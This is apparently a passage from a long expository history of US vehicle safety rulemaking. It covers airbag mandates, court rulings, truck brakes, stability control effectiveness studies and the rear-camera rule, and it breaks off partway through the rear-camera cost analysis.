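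Enforcement mattered after the laws had passed. By 1995 every state except New Hampshire had a belt-use law, but belt use kept rising, from 58% in 1994 to 86% in 2012. Kahane attributes much of this increase to campaigns that combined publicity with police enforcement. States also strengthened their laws. The number that let police stop a car solely because someone inside wasn't belted rose from nine in 1993 to 33 in 2012.

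## Industry resistance and the courts: the airbag

Carmakers fitted lap belts to every new car before any federal rule required them, but they fought the airbag for about twenty years. The Department of Transportation proposed requiring airbags in 1969, when no car on sale had one. Since 1967, Standard 208 had required only seat belts, which many people did not wear. The department proposed amending the standard to require "passive restraints", devices that protect occupants without any action on their part. Airbags qualified because they inflate when a sensor detects a crash, and NHTSA later also accepted belts that wrap around the occupant automatically.

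*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) is a detailed history of the fight. Albaum admits that he was not neutral, because he sat on the board of IIHS, which campaigned for airbags, and worked for an insurer that supported them. But he draws on White House files, sworn testimony and interviews with many of those involved.

### Two years from the White House

NHTSA's early versions of the rule gave carmakers until the summer of 1973 to protect people in the front seats. Every carmaker asked for more time. Chrysler said it could not meet the deadline and did not know when it could. In June 1971, Ford argued in newspaper advertisements that airbags would protect people no better than a fastened seat belt, and that the industry could not test airbags properly by 1973.

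Ford also bypassed the agency and appealed directly to President Nixon. Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca met him on April 27, 1971, and Nixon secretly recorded the conversation. Iacocca complained about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags, and Nixon said he would see what he could do. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to have the transportation secretary, John Volpe, stop the airbag rules. Volpe protested in writing, but Nixon would not change his mind. An August 1971 memo by another aide, Peter Flanigan, supports Ehrlichman's account.

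Volpe then negotiated a compromise with the makers. In October 1971 his department proposed moving the deadline to August 1975. Until then, makers could instead fit an ignition interlock to make people buckle up, though nobody had studied whether it worked. Flanigan told Nixon that the companies found the deal "entirely acceptable" but would say in public that they had wanted a later date.

Nixon removed Volpe after the 1972 election. Nader, in *Deflating the Airbag*, attributes this partly to Volpe's support for airbags, while Albaum says Nixon replaced every cabinet member he did not consider loyal.

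### The ruling on the test dummy

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors and many foreign makers challenged the rule in court, but General Motors (GM) did not. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, the Sixth Circuit accepted most of NHTSA's case. It found that the industry had already solved or was working on the problems the makers cited, such as noise and unreliable sensors. But two of the three judges held that the specifications for the crash-test dummy were too loose. The third, William Miller, thought NHTSA could leave makers to work out precise measurements as they developed the technology.

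Miller's dissent gave NHTSA grounds for an appeal to the Supreme Court, but the agency chose to replace the test dummy instead. In August 1973, it adopted a more precise one that GM had helped design.

The ruling suspended the requirement until NHTSA had a well-defined test. Replacing the dummy took eight months, which gave GM a reason to wait. GM had planned to build 100,000 cars with airbags in model year 1974 and a million in 1975. In June 1973 its president, Edward Cole, told the government that these plans were on hold because NHTSA had not settled the test. After NHTSA settled it, GM cut the targets to 50,000 and 100,000.

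### The interlock backlash

The court had left the interlock option in place, and most automakers chose it for their 1974 models. GM, Chrysler and American Motors had asked NHTSA to drop it, warning that faults would annoy customers. The interlock did increase belt use. IIHS found that 44% of city drivers in cars with interlocks wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% in cars with only a buzzer and a warning light.

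Drivers hated the interlock anyway. Newspapers reported that faulty interlocks had stranded motorists, and many owners had theirs disconnected. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to ban the requirement. The law that followed in October also gave Congress 60 days to veto any future rule requiring restraints other than belts.

Unlike the interlock, the airbag required no action from the driver. But officials now expected the public to resent any safety device the government forced on it, and NHTSA cited the interlock debate as a reason to delay its decision on passive restraints. In 1975 the agency moved the deadline back another year, to August 1976.

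### Ten thousand airbag cars

GM sold just over 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, and the industry took this as proof that buyers did not want them. Survey results conflicted. Chrysler reported in 1972 that 84% of the couples it questioned preferred belts and 3% preferred airbags, but it had first shown them a list with many drawbacks for airbags and few for belts. A 1971 survey that GM did not publish at the time found that about half of respondents preferred airbags, even after hearing the price.

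Sources also disagree about how hard GM tried to sell airbags. The Wall Street Journal reported in 1976 that dealers had discouraged customers from ordering them, and a later GM president said that the company "didn't really push" them. But a study for NHTSA found no lack of commitment at GM and attributed the poor sales to uninterested dealers and buyers' worries. The oil crisis had also cut sales of the large cars that offered airbags. Given these other explanations, the poor sales are weak evidence of how people would have reacted to an airbag that came with every car.

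NHTSA had little crash data on airbags. By April 1976 they had inflated in only 89 crashes on the road, four of them fatal. James Gregory, the departing head of NHTSA, called the lack of data the "Achilles heel" of the case for airbags but still recommended requiring them. Kahane, then an analyst at the agency, calculated that fewer than four deaths would be expected if airbags were as effective as the agency estimated, and he was right that the estimate was too high. More data were unlikely soon, because suppliers had stopped work on production and one said it would not start without a mandate.

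### Suspension, revival and repeal

At a public meeting in May 1975, GM forecast that airbags would add $218 to the price of a car, cut new-car sales by 5% and cost more than 100,000 jobs. In December 1976 William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, announced that airbags worked, were affordable and would help prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But he declined to require them because he believed most Americans would reject them.

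Coleman instead persuaded carmakers to sell several hundred thousand cars with passive restraints as a demonstration. The agreements let them withdraw if the government proposed a new rule, and Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, proposed one within three months. Adams doubted that the law allowed a secretary to reject a safety measure because consumers might resist it. His 1977 rule required passive restraints in large cars from model year 1982 and in all cars by model year 1984. Congress did not veto it, and an appeals court upheld it in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979).

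By 1981 the industry was losing money, and Chrysler had needed a federal loan guarantee to avoid bankruptcy. The Reagan administration reopened the rule, citing the industry's difficulties, and NHTSA repealed it that October. The agency said that it still thought airbags worked but that makers' plans had changed. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but makers now planned to comply in the weakest way, with automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off, which gave NHTSA its main reason for the repeal. It concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might achieve very little.

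State Farm and an association of insurers sued. Justice White's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) held that the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal ground for striking down an agency's decision. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags alone. Five also held that the agency had dismissed detachable belts too quickly, because an automatic belt works automatically again once someone reattaches it. The Court did not order NHTSA to require airbags, but it held that an agency repealing a rule must give more reasons than one that never issued a rule.

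### The makers change course

Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued the replacement rule in 1984, and its phase-in began in September 1986, according to a Department of Justice brief. Automakers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, and that choice later protected them from some injury lawsuits under *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The rule would have lapsed if states covering two-thirds of the population had passed adequate belt-use laws, but many of the laws fell short of the federal criteria, so the rule stayed in force.

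Most makers first chose automatic belts, as they had planned to do in 1981. But buyers thought airbags were safer, according to Albaum, and by the early 1990s driver airbags had become a strong selling point. Iacocca had lobbied Nixon against airbags, but in 1988 Chrysler, which he then ran, began making them standard on several models.

In 1991 Congress ordered NHTSA to require airbags for both front seats, ending the choice between airbags and automatic belts. The new law met far less resistance than Standard 208 had, because automakers were already switching to airbags.

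### Where the time went

The table tracks the deadline for every new car to protect people in the front seats automatically. The last row gives the deadline for airbags specifically.

| Decision | Who acted | Main argument | New deadline | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rules, 1970–71 | NHTSA | Too few people wear belts | August 1973 | – |
| Delay, 1971 | Nixon, Volpe and the makers | Makers need time and are short of money | August 1975 | 2 years |
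| Delay, 1975 | NHTSA | The interlock has angered the public | August 1976 | 1 year |
| Suspension, 1976, and new rule, 1977 | Coleman, then Adams | The public will reject airbags; makers then need lead time | September 1983 | 7 years |
| Repeal, 1981, and new rule, 1984 | NHTSA under Reagan, then Dole | Makers plan belts that owners can detach | September 1989 | 6 years |
| Airbag law, 1991 | Congress | Belts should no longer count | September 1997 | 8 years |

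Presidents and their appointees at the Department of Transportation made most of the decisions that moved the deadline from 1973 to 1989, giving automakers much of the delay they wanted. Automakers lost most of their arguments in court, but courts still held the requirement back twice. The 1972 ruling delayed it until NHTSA had a better test. That ruling also helped delay the GM cars that could have supplied crash data before Coleman's decision, a harm the table doesn't show. In August 1982, the appeals court that had overturned the repeal put off compliance until September 1983. The Supreme Court preserved the requirement in its 1983 decision.

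### Forecasts and outcomes

Some of the makers' cost forecasts were reasonable. Ford said in 1971 that airbags for the front seats would cost $100, or about $440 in 2002 dollars. GM's 1975 figure of $218 comes to about $730, and the $100 that Coleman expected in 1976 comes to about $315. Mashaw and Harfst report that NHTSA later put the real cost at $397 for a model year 2001 car. Ford's forecast was therefore nearly right, GM's was almost twice the real cost, and Coleman's was about a fifth too low. Airbags built in the 1970s would probably have cost more than those of 2001, which benefited from years of mass production.

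GM's forecast of lost sales looks worse, since airbags helped sell cars once makers promoted them. But GM's engineers estimated the airbag's effectiveness more accurately than the government did. In 1973 a GM panel reviewed 706 fatal crashes and concluded that airbags would have saved 18% of those who died. An actuary at Allstate, an insurer that supported airbags, called the sample biased. NHTSA eventually measured an effect of 12%, much closer to GM's estimate than to the agency's 1977 prediction of 40%.

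NHTSA credited airbags with saving 2,473 lives in 2002, far fewer than Coleman had promised. The government had badly oversold them, even considering that many older cars still had none and that most people by then wore seat belts, which left fewer lives for airbags to save.

Makers were also right about the danger to children. In 1972 researchers funded by GM reported tests with baboons in place of small children, showing that an inflating airbag could kill or seriously injure a child sitting too close. GM's engineers described a gentler design at the same conference. IIHS played down the danger after a 1975 survey in which only 123 of 4,602 children in cars sat where an airbag would hit them early in its inflation. The Department of Transportation concluded in 1976 that the hazard was not significant.

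Passenger airbags began killing children in the 1990s. IIHS counts more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 from front airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were children or infants. Short drivers who sat close to the steering wheel were also at risk. More than 80% of the people killed were unbelted or wearing their belts improperly.

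The federal test had contributed to the problem by requiring airbags to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, which favored fast, forceful inflation. NHTSA began allowing less powerful airbags in 1997. In 2000 it issued a rule requiring all new cars to have "advanced" airbags, which pose less risk to children and small adults, by September 2006. Nearly 90% of the deaths that IIHS counted were in vehicles made before 1998.

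Airbags saved many times more people than they killed, but that does not show whether NHTSA should have required them in 1973. Few adults wore seat belts then, so airbags would have saved more of them than they did in the 1990s. But another IIHS survey in 1975 found only 7% of children properly restrained, so the early designs might also have killed more children. There was too little evidence from cars on the road to tell which effect would have been larger.

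### Truck brakes and proof from the road

In the other major court fight of the 1970s, over antilock brakes for heavy trucks, the judges did have evidence from trucks in use. Standard 121 took effect for trucks in March 1975, and manufacturers needed stronger front brakes and antilock systems to meet its stopping distances. Paccar, which builds Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, challenged the standard along with two trade associations. They argued that the systems were unreliable, unnecessary and too expensive, and witnesses put the cost at $1,200 to $1,500 per truck.

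In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), Judge Ely agreed with NHTSA that trucks needed better brakes, but the new equipment kept failing. One freight company found that 65% of the antilock devices malfunctioned on the trailers it checked, and GM found 59% not working in its own check. These samples were small, but the failures were dangerous. Radio interference could make brakes fail without warning, and a truck with strong front brakes and a failed antilock system could be harder to control than an older truck. Some drivers had disconnected the warning lights, and Greyhound had disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses.

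NHTSA had done little to check these reports. In the summer of 1975 it tested three tractor-trailers built to the standard. The court struck down the required stopping distances from 60 miles per hour and told the agency it needed more convincing data from vehicles in use before it could require antilock systems again.

These failure rates gave the court good reason to intervene. But its remedy also removed most of the demand that might have led suppliers to fix the equipment, so proof that the equipment worked had to come from fleets abroad. It took until 1999, 21 years after the ruling, for all new American trucks to have antilock brakes again. The 1995 rule that brought them back cost an estimated $400 million a year, plus $232 million in operating costs (Coglianese 2013, *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*).

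### Whether the courts froze rulemaking

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Mashaw and Harfst (1990) argued that defeats like these led NHTSA to turn from writing rules to recalling cars. Judges struck down rules over flaws the agency had little reason to expect, such as the stiffness of a test dummy's neck, but in the same years they made recalls easy to defend. NHTSA only had to show that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times, without proving why it failed or that anyone was hurt. Inside the agency, lawyers and cost-benefit analysts gained power over engineers. Makers recalled about 15 million vehicles between 1966 and 1970 and over 39 million between 1976 and 1980.

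Coglianese, a law professor who studies regulation with statistics, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the evidence did not support this account. He accepted that NHTSA's final-rule documents fell from an average of 49 a year in its first decade to 19 in its second. But he thought other causes were more plausible than court losses, including changing budgets, weaker public support and the fact that a new agency writes its basic rules first.

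Coglianese also denied that rulemaking had stalled. The auto safety section of the federal rulebook grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002. Safety standards added an average of $268 to the cost of a car in 1968–78 and $760 in 1991–2001, both in 2002 dollars. The recall figures were a poor measure of NHTSA's activity, since manufacturers started many recalls themselves. He also cited a study of federal agencies in general, which found that those facing many lawsuits issued rules slightly faster than others.

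Mashaw and Harfst replied in 2017 that most of the later rules had little effect. About 98% of the cost of safety standards in a model year 2001 car came from standards already in force for 1974 models or from later upgrades to two of them. Those upgrades, $397 for dual airbags and $129 for side-crash protection, account for nearly all of the increase since 1974. Congress had ordered the airbags, so their cost is weak evidence of how willing the agency was to act alone.

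On this evidence, NHTSA kept writing rules, but few of them changed cars much. It is harder to say how far the courts were responsible. The agency issued a new airbag rule five years after losing in the Sixth Circuit and successfully defended it in court, so the loss did not stop it. The 1981 repeal had more to do with a new administration and the industry's financial trouble. Mashaw and Harfst's argument better explains why later rules mostly copied industry practice.

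## Crash evidence and rules that follow adoption: stability control

When NHTSA defended its truck brake standard in 1978, it had little evidence of how antilock systems performed on the road. By the time it required electronic stability control in new cars in 2007, it had data on thousands of crashes involving vehicles that already had the system. Carmakers accepted the rule without going to court. But many already planned to fit stability control, so it is unclear how many lives the rule itself saved.

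### How stability control works

A car going around a bend also rotates about a vertical axis, and its yaw rate is how fast it rotates. NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), gives the example of a car that takes 10 seconds to drive halfway around a circle. Its heading changes by 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees per second.

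Stability control checks whether the car is rotating as fast as its path requires. Sensors measure its speed, *v*, its sideways acceleration, *a*, and its yaw rate, which is how fast it rotates. A car following a circle of radius *r* has a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r* and a yaw rate of *v*/*r*, so the computer can calculate the correct yaw rate as *a*/*v*. At 20 meters per second (about 45 mph) with a sideways acceleration of 4 meters per second squared, the correct yaw rate is 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second. If the yaw sensor reads 20 degrees per second, the back of the car is starting to slide outward.

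If the rear wheels slide in a left-hand bend, the computer briefly brakes the right front wheel, which turns the car back toward its path. If the front wheels slide and the car runs wide, the computer brakes the left rear wheel. It also cuts engine power. The driver only has to keep steering where he or she wants to go. Without the system, the driver has to steer briefly the other way to stop a spin, which few drivers manage in a panic.

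Stability control should mainly prevent crashes in which a single vehicle goes out of control and leaves the road. Most rollovers happen this way, usually when the vehicle hits a curb, a ditch or soft soil. Rollovers killed 10,836 people in cars and light trucks in 2005, about a third of all occupants killed. Stability control doesn't help a driver who has fallen asleep, and it can't create grip, so a car going much too fast will still drift off the road, though it won't spin.

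Researchers at the University of Iowa tested stability control with 120 ordinary drivers in a simulator. The drivers faced a vehicle backing into their lane, a bend that tightened unexpectedly and a sudden gust of wind. They lost control in 50 of 179 runs without the system and in 6 of 179 runs with it. In a second experiment, on a simulated wet road, 38% lost control without the system and 2% with it. But NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007), the agency's study of the rule's costs and benefits, adds that the number of crashes in the second experiment did not differ significantly with and without the system. Measuring how many crashes stability control prevented required crash records.

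### Comparing two kinds of crash

Comparing the crash rates of cars with and without stability control would be misleading. The first cars to have it were expensive, and their owners may have driven more or less than other people, or more carefully. NHTSA instead compared two kinds of crash within each group of cars: those the system might prevent and those it should not affect. It had used the same logic for airbags when it compared frontal crashes with other kinds. The formula is:

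Effectiveness = 1 − (A₁/B₁)/(A₀/B₀)

A is the number of crashes the feature might prevent, and B is the number of control crashes, which the feature should not affect. The subscript 1 means cars with the feature, and 0 means cars without it.

Suppose that cars without stability control had 200 loss-of-control crashes and 1,000 control crashes, a ratio of 0.20, while cars with it had 60 and 500, a ratio of 0.12. Effectiveness is 1 − 0.12/0.20, or 40%. The equipped cars had half as many control crashes, which implies half the exposure to risk, so without the system they would be expected to have about 100 loss-of-control crashes instead of 60.

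This method cancels out anything that changes both kinds of crash in the same proportion, such as the number of cars or how far people drive them, but not differences that affect only one kind. For example, if owners of equipped cars rarely drove on winding country roads at night, they would have fewer loss-of-control crashes even if the system did nothing.

The control crashes must also be a type that the feature doesn't affect. Suppose stability control had prevented a tenth of the control crashes in the example. Without it, the equipped cars would have had about 556 control crashes and about 111 loss-of-control crashes. The true effectiveness would then be 46%, and the formula would have understated it.

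### The crash studies

NHTSA published its first study in September 2004. It compared particular models that had stability control as standard with earlier versions of the same models that lacked it, leaving out models that offered it as an option. The control group was all crashes involving more than one vehicle. Police records from five states, covering 1997 to 2002, gave these figures for cars:

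- With stability control: 699 single-vehicle crashes and 14,090 multi-vehicle crashes.
- Without it: 1,483 single-vehicle crashes and 19,444 multi-vehicle crashes.

The ratios are 0.050 with stability control and 0.076 without it, so the system reduced single-vehicle crashes by 35%, with a margin of error from 29% to 41%. For SUVs the reduction was 67%.

IIHS published a study the following month and found reductions of 41% in single-vehicle crashes and 56% in fatal ones. In 2006 NHTSA expanded its study to seven states and used a stricter control group, which included vehicles that were parked or moving very slowly, vehicles hit from behind, and vehicles whose drivers were not at fault in a crash on a dry road. The table gives the percentage reductions in single-vehicle crashes from these studies and a later update.

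| Study | Vehicles | All single-vehicle crashes | Fatal single-vehicle crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 2004 | Cars | 35% | 30% |
| NHTSA, 2004 | SUVs | 67% | 63% |
| IIHS, 2004 | Cars and SUVs | 41% | 56% |
| NHTSA, 2006 | Cars | 34% | 35% |
| NHTSA, 2006 | SUVs | 59% | 67% |
| NHTSA, 2011 | Cars | – | 55% |
| NHTSA, 2011 | Light trucks and vans | – | 50% |

The 2006 study also found that stability control prevented 71% of single-vehicle rollovers in cars and 84% in SUVs. Researchers in Japan, Sweden and Germany, and at the University of Michigan, found large benefits too, so the result is unlikely to be due to one agency's choice of method.

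The size of the benefit was less certain. Mercedes-Benz and BMW models made up 61% of the car sample in the 2004 study, and most of the rest were luxury models from General Motors. The SUV figure for fatal crashes was based on only 25 single-vehicle crashes of equipped SUVs. NHTSA got similar results for cars from a regression that adjusted for the vehicle's age and model and the driver's age and sex, but the regression couldn't adjust for how carefully people drove.

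One result of the 2006 study suggests that some bias may have remained. In the state records, cars with stability control were 34% less likely than expected to hit pedestrians, cyclists or animals. Stability control may help a driver swerve around someone, but an effect as large as the one on single-vehicle crashes is surprising. In the fatal crash records, cars with stability control had 38% more of these collisions than expected, though that difference could easily have been due to chance. The study found no clear effect for SUVs in either set of records.

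The 2011 figures come from a later notice, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. The estimated reduction in fatal single-vehicle car crashes rose from 35% to 55%, above the earlier margin of error of 20% to 51%. The figure for larger vehicles fell, perhaps partly because the newer group included pickups and vans as well as SUVs. NHTSA was right in 2007 that the system saved many lives, but it probably underestimated the benefit for cars and may have overestimated it for larger vehicles.

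### From the 2005 order to the final rule

In August 2005, Congress ordered NHTSA to set performance criteria for reducing rollovers "consistent with stability enhancing technologies", but did not name stability control. The deadlines were October 1, 2006, for a proposal and April 1, 2009, for a final rule. NHTSA was already studying stability control. It published its proposal on September 18, 2006, and the final rule in April 2007, two years ahead of the deadline.

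The agency needed a repeatable test, which its early airbag rule had lacked. It chose a swerve at 50 mph in which a machine steers one way, then the other, holds that angle for half a second, and straightens the wheel. One second later, the car's yaw rate must be no more than 35% of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20%. Because a car that hardly responded to steering could easily meet those limits, most vehicles must also move at least 6 feet sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start of the swerve.

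NHTSA could not find an equally reliable test of how well a system keeps a car from running wide. Such a test needs a slippery surface, and testers can't reproduce the same grip each time. The agency estimated that further research would take several years, so it required the necessary equipment directly, using a definition adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers.

This approach tied the rule to existing designs. BorgWarner and Delphi, two parts suppliers, objected that the rule favored systems that use the brakes over newer ideas such as active steering. NHTSA replied that nobody had shown the alternatives worked. Public Citizen, a consumer group that Nader founded, wanted the rule to require roll stability control, an extra function that brakes hard when a vehicle is about to tip over. NHTSA refused because it had too little data on whether the function prevented crashes. Public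 Citizen's *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* welcomed the final rule's faster schedule but said the rule was still not strict enough.

By requiring crash data, NHTSA thus put newer technology at a disadvantage. A rule based on such data will usually describe products that have been on sale for years.

### Why the rule met so little resistance

The share of new light vehicles with stability control had risen from about 10% in model year 2003 to 29% in 2006. NHTSA designed the phase-in around confidential production plans from six makers, which together built about 87% of new light vehicles. It knew from these plans that makers intended to reach 71% by 2011. It first proposed that 30%, 60% and 90% of each maker's vehicles comply in model years 2009, 2010 and 2011. After reviewing the plans and public comments, it raised these shares to 55%, 75% and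 95%, with all vehicles to comply from model year 2012.

Even the faster schedule required little of carmakers at first. They could earn credits by exceeding the required share early and use them in later years. NHTSA also avoided making any company add stability control during the phase-in to a model that was not already due to offer it at least as an option. Companies that sold fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year in the United States had until September 2011 to comply.

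The 98% pass rate for existing systems comes from NHTSA's 2006 proposal. The agency and a carmakers' association had tested 62 vehicles, and 61 passed. The other needed only minor reprogramming. But the figure applies only to the driving test as first proposed. Many cars lacked the standard switches and warning lights that the rule also required, so NHTSA gave carmakers until the end of the phase-in to add them.

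NHTSA put the average cost at about $58 per vehicle, much less than the price of the equipment. A car with neither antilock brakes nor stability control needed both, at $368 and $111, or $479 in total. But carmakers planned to have antilock brakes on almost 93% of vehicles and stability control on 71% by 2011, which made the rule easy for them to accept. Those plans also lowered the average, because NHTSA divided the cost of equipping the rest, $985 million a year, among all 17 million vehicles sold.

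### What the mandate added

NHTSA estimated that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. It credited only 1,547 to 2,534 of these to the rule and the rest to what makers already planned to do. The lower figure comes from a simple calculation:

1. In 2005, 7,717 people died in single-vehicle car crashes of the kind that stability control might prevent. Makers planned to leave 35% of new cars without the system, which gives 2,701 deaths. Preventing 35% of those would save 945 lives.
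2. The figure for light trucks was 7,480 deaths. Makers planned to leave 23% of them without the system, which gives 1,720 deaths. Preventing 35% of those would save 602 lives.
3. Together, these make 1,547 lives.

The higher figure assumes the system works as well in all light trucks as it did in SUVs, and it includes some multi-vehicle crashes.

Both figures assume that without a rule, makers would have stopped at 71% permanently. Mashaw and Harfst reject this. They point out that Ford announced in September 2006 that all its light vehicles would have stability control by model year 2010. They also argue that a company would have risked lawsuits by leaving out a cheap feature that most competitors included. They extend the trend from 2003 through the planned 71% in 2011 and conclude that makers would have reached full adoption between 2012 and 2015 without any rule, though they say they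 can't be certain because NHTSA would not release the makers' plans.

The published percentages allow a rough check of Mashaw and Harfst's range. They rose from 29% in 2006 to 71% in 2011, an average of 8.4 percentage points a year. At that pace, makers would have reached 100% in model year 2015, at the late end of the range. To reach 100% in 2012, they would have had to add 29 points in a single year.

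A straight line may also be too optimistic, because new features usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they reach the cheapest models. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the 2006 and 2011 figures would reach 95% in model year 2017 and 99% in 2022. This curve also fits the earlier data better, since it implies that 12% of vehicles had the system in 2003, close to the actual 10%, while the straight line implies 4%.

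The next table shows how much the estimate of lives saved depends on this choice. The calculation for the last two rows counts the vehicles from model year 2012 onward that would have lacked stability control without the rule, assuming sales of 17 million a year. It divides that count by about 240 million registered vehicles, then multiplies the result by the 5,300 to 9,600 lives that full adoption would save. It leaves out the phase-in years, when the credits meant that the rule added stability control to few vehicles.

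| What makers would have done without a rule | Full adoption | Lives the rule saves each year |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at 71%, as NHTSA assumed | Never | 1,547 to 2,534, indefinitely |
| Continued in a straight line | 2015 | About 140 to 250 at its peak |
| Followed an S-shaped curve | 99% by 2022 | About 310 to 560 at its peak |

In the last two cases, the benefit shrinks as the extra vehicles wear out. Mashaw and Harfst are therefore probably right that NHTSA claimed too much, though their dates for full adoption look a few years too early. Even the smallest benefit estimated in the table is well worth $58 per vehicle.

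All these estimates assume that makers would have reached the planned 71% without a rule. Some of that planned growth may have been preparation for a mandate that everyone expected. Makers gave NHTSA their plans in the summer of 2006, almost a year after Congress had ordered a rule, and Ford made its announcement five days before the proposal. The rise from 10% to 29% between 2003 and 2006 is better evidence of voluntary behavior, since makers would have settled most of their 2006 models before the order. At that pace they would have reached only about 61% by 2011 and 100% in 2018. The rule could therefore have contributed more than the last two rows suggest.

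The number of lives actually saved is harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2017 that stability control might save more than 1,362 lives a year once all vehicles had it, far below NHTSA's forecast. It took the figure from Kahane's review, which ends in 2012, when only about 22% of light vehicles had the system. NHTSA's forecast implies roughly 1,200 to 2,100 lives saved a year at that share. The 1,362 figure would make more sense as an estimate for 2012 alone, and it would then support the forecast.

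### The side-impact pledge and rule

The 2007 side-impact rule followed a voluntary pledge that automakers made in December 2003. Mashaw and Harfst describe what followed the pledge as a race between Congress and NHTSA to require what the industry had already promised. NHTSA proposed the rule in May 2004, Congress ordered one in August 2005, and NHTSA issued the final rule in September 2007, saying it would "broaden and fortify" the automakers' efforts.

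According to Mashaw and Harfst, the pledge covered only head injuries to the driver. NHTSA's rule also required protection for the front passenger and for the chest and abdomen, but Mashaw and Harfst doubt that this made much difference. By 2002, 38% of cars already had side airbags that protected the chest and abdomen, and carmakers were competing on the number of airbags they offered. A company that protected only the driver would also have risked lawsuits from injured passengers.

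But these extra requirements did matter to the makers, who questioned whether parts of the proposal were practicable. After the final rule, they won an extra year to begin the phase-in and another to finish it. NHTSA took 40 months to turn this proposal into a final rule, compared with seven for stability control, even though the makers had already promised to meet part of it. NHTSA also started with weaker evidence, since the first sound estimate of how side airbags performed in real crashes did not appear until 2007.

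### A testable claim

These cases suggest that NHTSA will finish a rule within about a year of proposing it if crash data show a large benefit and most products already pass the required test. The stability control rule for cars met both conditions and took seven months, while the side-impact rule met neither fully and took more than three years. This claim can be checked against later rules.

Stability control for heavy vehicles is a harder test. In its 2012 proposal, NHTSA expected 80% of new large buses to have the system that year, but only 26% of new truck tractors, the front units that pull trailers. In its preliminary impact analysis, the agency concluded that existing systems would need slight modifications at most. Still, the final rule, NHTSA (2015), came three years after the proposal. The 26% for tractors was close to the 29% for light vehicles in 2006, so neither current sales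 nor the pass rate of existing systems explains the slower rulemaking. But adoption was growing more slowly for tractors, which had gone from 14% to 26% in three years, or about 4 points a year, while makers of light vehicles were planning to add more than 8 points a year. Manufacturers' plans may predict the speed of a rule better than the number of vehicles that already have the feature.

The lap belt suggests that wide adoption can be enough to lead to a mandate without crash data. NHTSA's predecessor issued the lap belt rule two months after proposing it, nine years before the first sound estimate of the belt's effect in crashes. Strong crash data on a feature that few makers have adopted are hard to find, because the data come from cars that already have the feature. Adoption and evidence therefore tend to grow together, and the history of car safety can't fully separate their effects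 on rulemaking. The distinction matters for AI safeguards, which developers can adopt widely even though no comparable data on the safeguards' effects exist.

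## Deadlines set by Congress: rear cameras and overdue rules

Rear cameras were a harder case for NHTSA than stability control, for which it had issued a rule two years before Congress's deadline. When Congress ordered a rule on what drivers can see behind them, NHTSA had spent years arguing that the benefits would not justify the cost. It still issued the rule, but three years after the deadline.

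### Parents against the agency's figures

On October 19, 2002, Greg Gulbransen, a doctor, ran over his two-year-old son, Cameron, while reversing his SUV in his driveway. He recalled in Edmunds' *preventing backover deaths* that he had felt a small bump. Drivers often can't see a small child close behind a large vehicle. In one television demonstration, 17 children fitted into the blind spot of one SUV.

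Safety groups call these crashes backovers. NHTSA later estimated that backovers by cars and light trucks killed 210 people a year and injured 15,000. Children under five made up 31% of those killed, and people aged 70 or over made up 26%.

Supporters first introduced a bill in 2003, and parents who had lost children testified for it. In 2005 NHTSA's administrator, Jeffrey Runge, told a House subcommittee that the costs and benefits made a mandate "a little tough to justify". The agency preferred to leave cameras to the market, so that people without children would not have to pay for them. The automakers' main trade association also opposed the bill for years, though it supported the final version.

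President Bush signed the *Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007* on February 28, 2008. The act gave NHTSA three years to issue a rule expanding the view behind vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, and required full compliance within four years of the rule. But if the secretary of transportation decided a deadline could not be met, the secretary could set a new one and explain why to two congressional committees.

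### Postponements and a lawsuit

NHTSA proposed its rule in December 2010, less than three months before the final version was due. The proposal would have required 10% of new vehicles to comply by September 2012, 40% a year later and all of them by September 2014, according to the trade magazine Work Truck.

The Department of Transportation sent a final draft of the rear-camera rule to the White House budget office in November 2011. The draft stayed there for 19 months, according to Public Citizen's *Eliminating cars' blind spots to save lives*. In June 2013 the department withdrew it, saying it needed more research, and moved the deadline to January 2015. Public Citizen counts this as the fourth postponement, while Mashaw and Harfst count five in all.

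Public Citizen sued in September 2013 on behalf of Gulbransen, another parent and three safety and consumer groups. The federal appeals court in New York was due to hear the case on April 1, 2014. The U.S. Department of Transportation issued the rule on March 31, so the judges never had to decide how often it could extend its own deadline. The last date the department had promised was still nine months away, and the lawsuit probably saved part of that time. The department said it had taken the time to get the policy right and make the rule achievable.

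### A rule that cost more than its benefits

The Act let makers use mirrors, sensors, cameras or other technology, but NHTSA's tests left cameras as the only practical choice. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), the final rule, estimates a device's effectiveness by multiplying three figures:

1. The share of backovers that a driver with the device could avoid by reacting perfectly. From 50 investigated crashes, NHTSA put this at 76% for a camera with a 130-degree view and 90% for one with a 180-degree view.
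2. The chance that the device detects or shows a person within its range, which is 100% for a camera.
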